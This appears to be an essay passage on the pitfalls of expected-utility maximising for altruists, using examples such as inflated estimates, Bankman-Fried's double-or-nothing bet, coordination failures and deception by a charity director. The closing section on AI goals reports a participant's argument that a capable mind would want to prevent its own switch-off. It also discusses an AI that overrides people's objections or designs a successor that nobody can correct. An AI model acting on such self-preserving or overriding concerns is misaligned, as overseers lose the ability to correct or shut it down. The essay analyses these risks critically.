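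Choosing the highest estimate can also lead her to the wrong project if some estimates are less reliable than others. With true values as before, and errors with a standard deviation of s, the best prediction of a project's true value is

$$\frac{\text{estimate}}{1+s^2}.$$

Suppose a well-tested project has an estimate of 2 and an s of 0.5. Its predicted value is 2/1.25, or 1.6. A speculative project has an estimate of 4 and an s of 3, so its predicted value is 4/10, or 0.4. The speculative project looks twice as good but is probably much worse. People with goals that reach centuries ahead are especially likely to make the mistake of choosing the higher estimate, because they often have to compare well-tested projects with speculative ones.

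### Double-or-nothing bets

Even an agent with accurate estimates can ruin itself if its utility is proportional to its wealth. Suppose a charitable fund has £1 million and can repeatedly stake everything on a bet with a 51% chance of doubling its money and a 49% chance of losing it all.

| Number of bets | Chance of having anything left | Fund if it wins every bet | Expected size of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
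| 1 | 51% | £2 million | £1.02 million |
| 5 | 3.5% | £32 million | £1.10 million |
| 10 | 0.12% | £1.02 billion | £1.22 million |
| 20 | About one in 700,000 | £1.05 trillion | £1.49 million |

Each bet multiplies the expected size of the fund by 1.02, so a fund that values every pound equally will always accept another. After ten bets, its expected size has grown by 22%, but the fund has almost certainly lost everything.

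Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave heavily to causes that effective altruists support, said he would accept a similar bet with the whole world at stake. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a 51% chance of gaining a second Earth and a 49% chance of everything disappearing. Bankman-Fried said he would keep taking such bets, as long as the second Earth really doubled the total value.

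FTX collapsed later that year, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. We can't infer from his answer to a hypothetical question why he committed the fraud. Before the trial, Ord said he didn't know Bankman-Fried's motives and that pride, shame and plain error might explain what happened. Ord also thought the real bets looked bad even by a maximiser's standards. The causes Bankman-Fried supported already had a lot of money, so gaining more would have helped them less than losing it would have hurt.

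Like Forethought's risk-averse AIs, an expected utility maximiser can refuse these bets if each extra pound matters less to it than the last. If the fund's utility is the square root of its size in millions of pounds, keeping its £1 million gives a utility of 1, while taking the bet gives an expected utility of 0.51 × √2, or about 0.72.

A small donor may still be right to value every pound equally. Suppose 10,000 donors have £1,000 each, and each makes ten of these bets independently. About twelve will win every time and end up with about £1 million each. Together, the donors will probably have more money than they started with, although nearly all of them will have lost their own. A fund that pays for most of the work on a disease can't rely on other donors' luck, so it has more reason to be careful.

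Bankman-Fried's hypothetical bet is harder to reject on these grounds, because someone might think that two Earths are twice as good as one. Ord pointed out that expected value theory has credible alternatives that favour caution. Someone unsure which theory is right already has a reason to hesitate before staking the world on one of them.

### Other people's plans

People who want to help on a large scale also have to consider what others will do. Hayward, in *Doing Our “Best”?*, imagines a graduate called Henry who wants to make the world better and asks an advice organisation how to do it. The organisation agrees that certain political reforms would do the most good, but says they would need the support of a great many people, which is unlikely. It advises him to earn a lot of money and donate it instead. Henry realises that many equally talented and idealistic graduates are getting the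 same advice. If they had all gone into politics, the reforms might well have succeeded.

Suppose there are 100 such graduates, and a reform that needs 80 of them in politics would do ten times as much good as all their donations. If Henry has no idea what the others will do, he might treat each of them as equally likely to choose politics or donating. The chance that at least 79 of the other 99 choose politics is then about one in a billion, so he donates. If they all reason like this, they all donate and achieve a tenth of what they could have. Yet each has chosen the option with the highest expected utility, given what he expected of the others.

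Hayward compares this with a simpler game for two altruists who can't talk to each other. If both choose option 1, they produce 20 units of good. If both choose option 2, they produce 10, and if they choose differently, they produce nothing. Treating the other person's choice as a coin toss works well here, because option 1 then has an expected value of 10 units and option 2 only 5. But many game theorists reject this reasoning, because it starts by assuming that the other person is equally likely to choose either option and ends by concluding that she will certainly choose option 1.

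As an alternative, Hayward proposes that each altruist can have a reason to play her part in the best plan the group could carry out. Henry would then have a reason to go into politics. But if too few of the others played their part, he would have done more good by donating. Hayward concludes that altruists have both kinds of reason and that neither is always the right guide. His practical solution is for people to become cooperative by habit, as trade unionists do when they value solidarity. Once Henry can rely on the others to join him, he will do more good in politics even by his own calculation.

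Hayward argues that the organisation can't solve the problem by telling everyone to choose politics, because the graduates are fully rational and would follow this advice only if they already had good reason to. This seems hasty, because the organisation could ask them to sign a pledge that takes effect only if at least 80 people sign. Signing would commit Henry to nothing if too few others signed, so he could sign and still maximise expected utility. But large political movements can seldom get such binding pledges, so the problem remains for them.

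Hayward's argument also counts only against altruists who maximise separately. Altruists who choose their best joint plan as a group are still maximising something, so acting as a group would do little to reassure people who disagreed with their aims.

Altruists with different aims can sometimes agree to cooperate. Ord imagines two friends who each plan to give $1,000 to opposite sides of a political campaign. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so they could do better by giving the $2,000 to a charity they both value. Each would need to trust that the other wouldn't have supported that charity anyway. That trust is harder to build with someone known to do whatever she thinks best in every case. Ord therefore thinks pushing for the last few per cent of your own goal can make you a poor partner.

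A single donor may also be unsure which moral outlook is right. Suppose she has £1,000 to give, and thinks there is a 10% chance that shrimps can suffer. If they can, each pound she spends on them does as much good as £1,000 spent on people. A pound spent on shrimps therefore has an expected value of 100, compared with 1 for a pound spent on people, so to maximise expected value she would give everything to the shrimps. Some effective altruists would instead divide the money in proportion to how plausible they find each outlook, with £900 for people and £100 for shrimps. This prevents a doubtful outlook from receiving the whole budget merely because the value at stake would be enormous if it were true.

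If the donor divides her money this way, she gives up a great deal of expected value by her own estimates, and she has no precise method for setting the shares. A very large fund might not need such a rule, because it would divide its money anyway once it had used up the best opportunities for helping shrimps. But the rule also protects the donor if her estimates are badly wrong, which is quite likely for a figure such as 1,000.

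### Whether a careful maximiser would avoid these mistakes

Defenders of maximising have a strong reply. A careful maximiser would reduce her estimates to allow for error, recognise when money brings diminishing returns, and consider how other people will respond. If she still exaggerated results to donors or bet the whole fund, she would be maximising badly.

She also doesn't have to make every decision by calculation. Ord distinguishes the standard that makes an act right from the method people should use to choose one. Someone who spends breakfast calculating which cereal will make her happiest will probably enjoy the meal less. Similarly, an altruist who asks each morning whether dishonesty would do more good is likely to find convenient excuses for it, so she may do more good by simply being honest.

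Suppose a charity director calculates that deceiving her donors would do 10 units of good. She knows that people who reach such conclusions are right only one time in ten, and that they do 5 units of harm when they are wrong. The expected value of the deception is then

$$0.1 \times 10 - 0.9 \times 5 = -3.5,$$

so she should stay honest even though her first calculation favoured lying. This is still expected utility maximising, with her own unreliability included in the calculation.

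The reply works well against the double-or-nothing bets and the inflated estimates, because the maximiser can correct for both. It works less well against Karnofsky's main worry, which is that the maximiser may have chosen the wrong quantity to maximise. Lowering an estimate helps if it is too high, but not if it measures the wrong thing. The charity in the earlier example could have a perfect count of the people it helped and still overlook the harm it did by deceiving donors.

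She could try to allow for this too, by giving some weight to several ideas of what is good. But she might leave out the right one or give it far too little weight. So she would also have to give some weight to values she hadn't thought of, and nobody knows how to set that weight reliably. In practice, this would make her behave much like the moderate person with mixed values whom Karnofsky recommends.

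Suppose the director becomes more confident and now thinks she is right 95% of the time. By the same calculation, deceiving her donors would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 9.25, so she would do it, whereas someone who valued honesty for its own sake might still refuse. The director could reply that she would do better to commit herself to honesty, since overconfidence is common and donors trust people who don't make exceptions. That seems right, but she would then have to keep the commitment even when she calculates that she should break it, so she could judge the commitment by its expected results but not each act.

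Karnofsky's advice therefore seems better for people, who often misjudge their own reliability. An agent that allowed for every kind of error could maximise safely, but nobody can be sure of having allowed for them all. Greater ability wouldn't necessarily help, because an agent could become extremely good at predicting the results of its actions and still be wrong about which results are good.

### Asking an AI to make things go well

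People may soon ask AI systems to help on a scale that no charity could attempt. In 2026, Jemal Young started an online discussion titled *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?* He accepted that one possible mechanism was training on tasks with no natural stopping point, such as keeping users as engaged as possible.

One participant thought the most straightforward way for a system to end up with large, long-term goals was for people to ask for them, by telling a capable system to make things really great for humanity. The system would then need something to guide its actions in whatever circumstances it met, however ambitious it had to be.

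The same participant gave the example of using AI to work out how to make later AI systems safe. Some researchers hope that an AI could design a far more capable successor that people could trust with the future. The designer's only direct influence would be through the design, but to complete it, the designer would have to answer many questions about what the future should be like. An AI that only knew how to finish well-defined tasks couldn't answer them.

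These arguments make it plausible that a very helpful AI would need open-ended guidance. But an AI could have guidance for every situation without being a maximiser. A good family doctor can advise on illnesses she has never seen, and her work has no natural end, but she doesn't try to make her patients as healthy as possible regardless of what else they want.

The participant gave another reason to expect any capable mind to have broad concerns. If you learned that your world was a simulation on somebody's computer, you would probably want to make sure nobody switched it off, although nothing in your life had prepared you to care about that. The participant added that a mind can have such concerns without an explicit, open-ended objective, as humans do. This is a good reason to expect an AI's concerns to broaden, but it doesn't show that the AI would maximise expected utility or keep gathering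 resources.

The wording of the request could matter a great deal. "Make things really great" sets a very high standard that an AI could meet in many ways, whereas "make things as good as possible" calls for the best way. An AI given the first instruction could look for a plan that most people would welcome, carry out part of it and ask them what they wanted next. It might still need enormous resources, and might never finish, because people's circumstances and wishes would keep changing. But it wouldn't have to override their objections for the sake of a slightly better future.

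The AI that designs its successor would have fewer chances to correct its mistakes. If people hand the future over to the successor, an error in its idea of what is good could last for a very long time, and there might be nobody able to object. A designer that chose whichever future scored highest would run the risk that worried Karnofsky, with everyone's future at stake. It could instead try to design a successor that left most questions about what is good for people to keep answering themselves.
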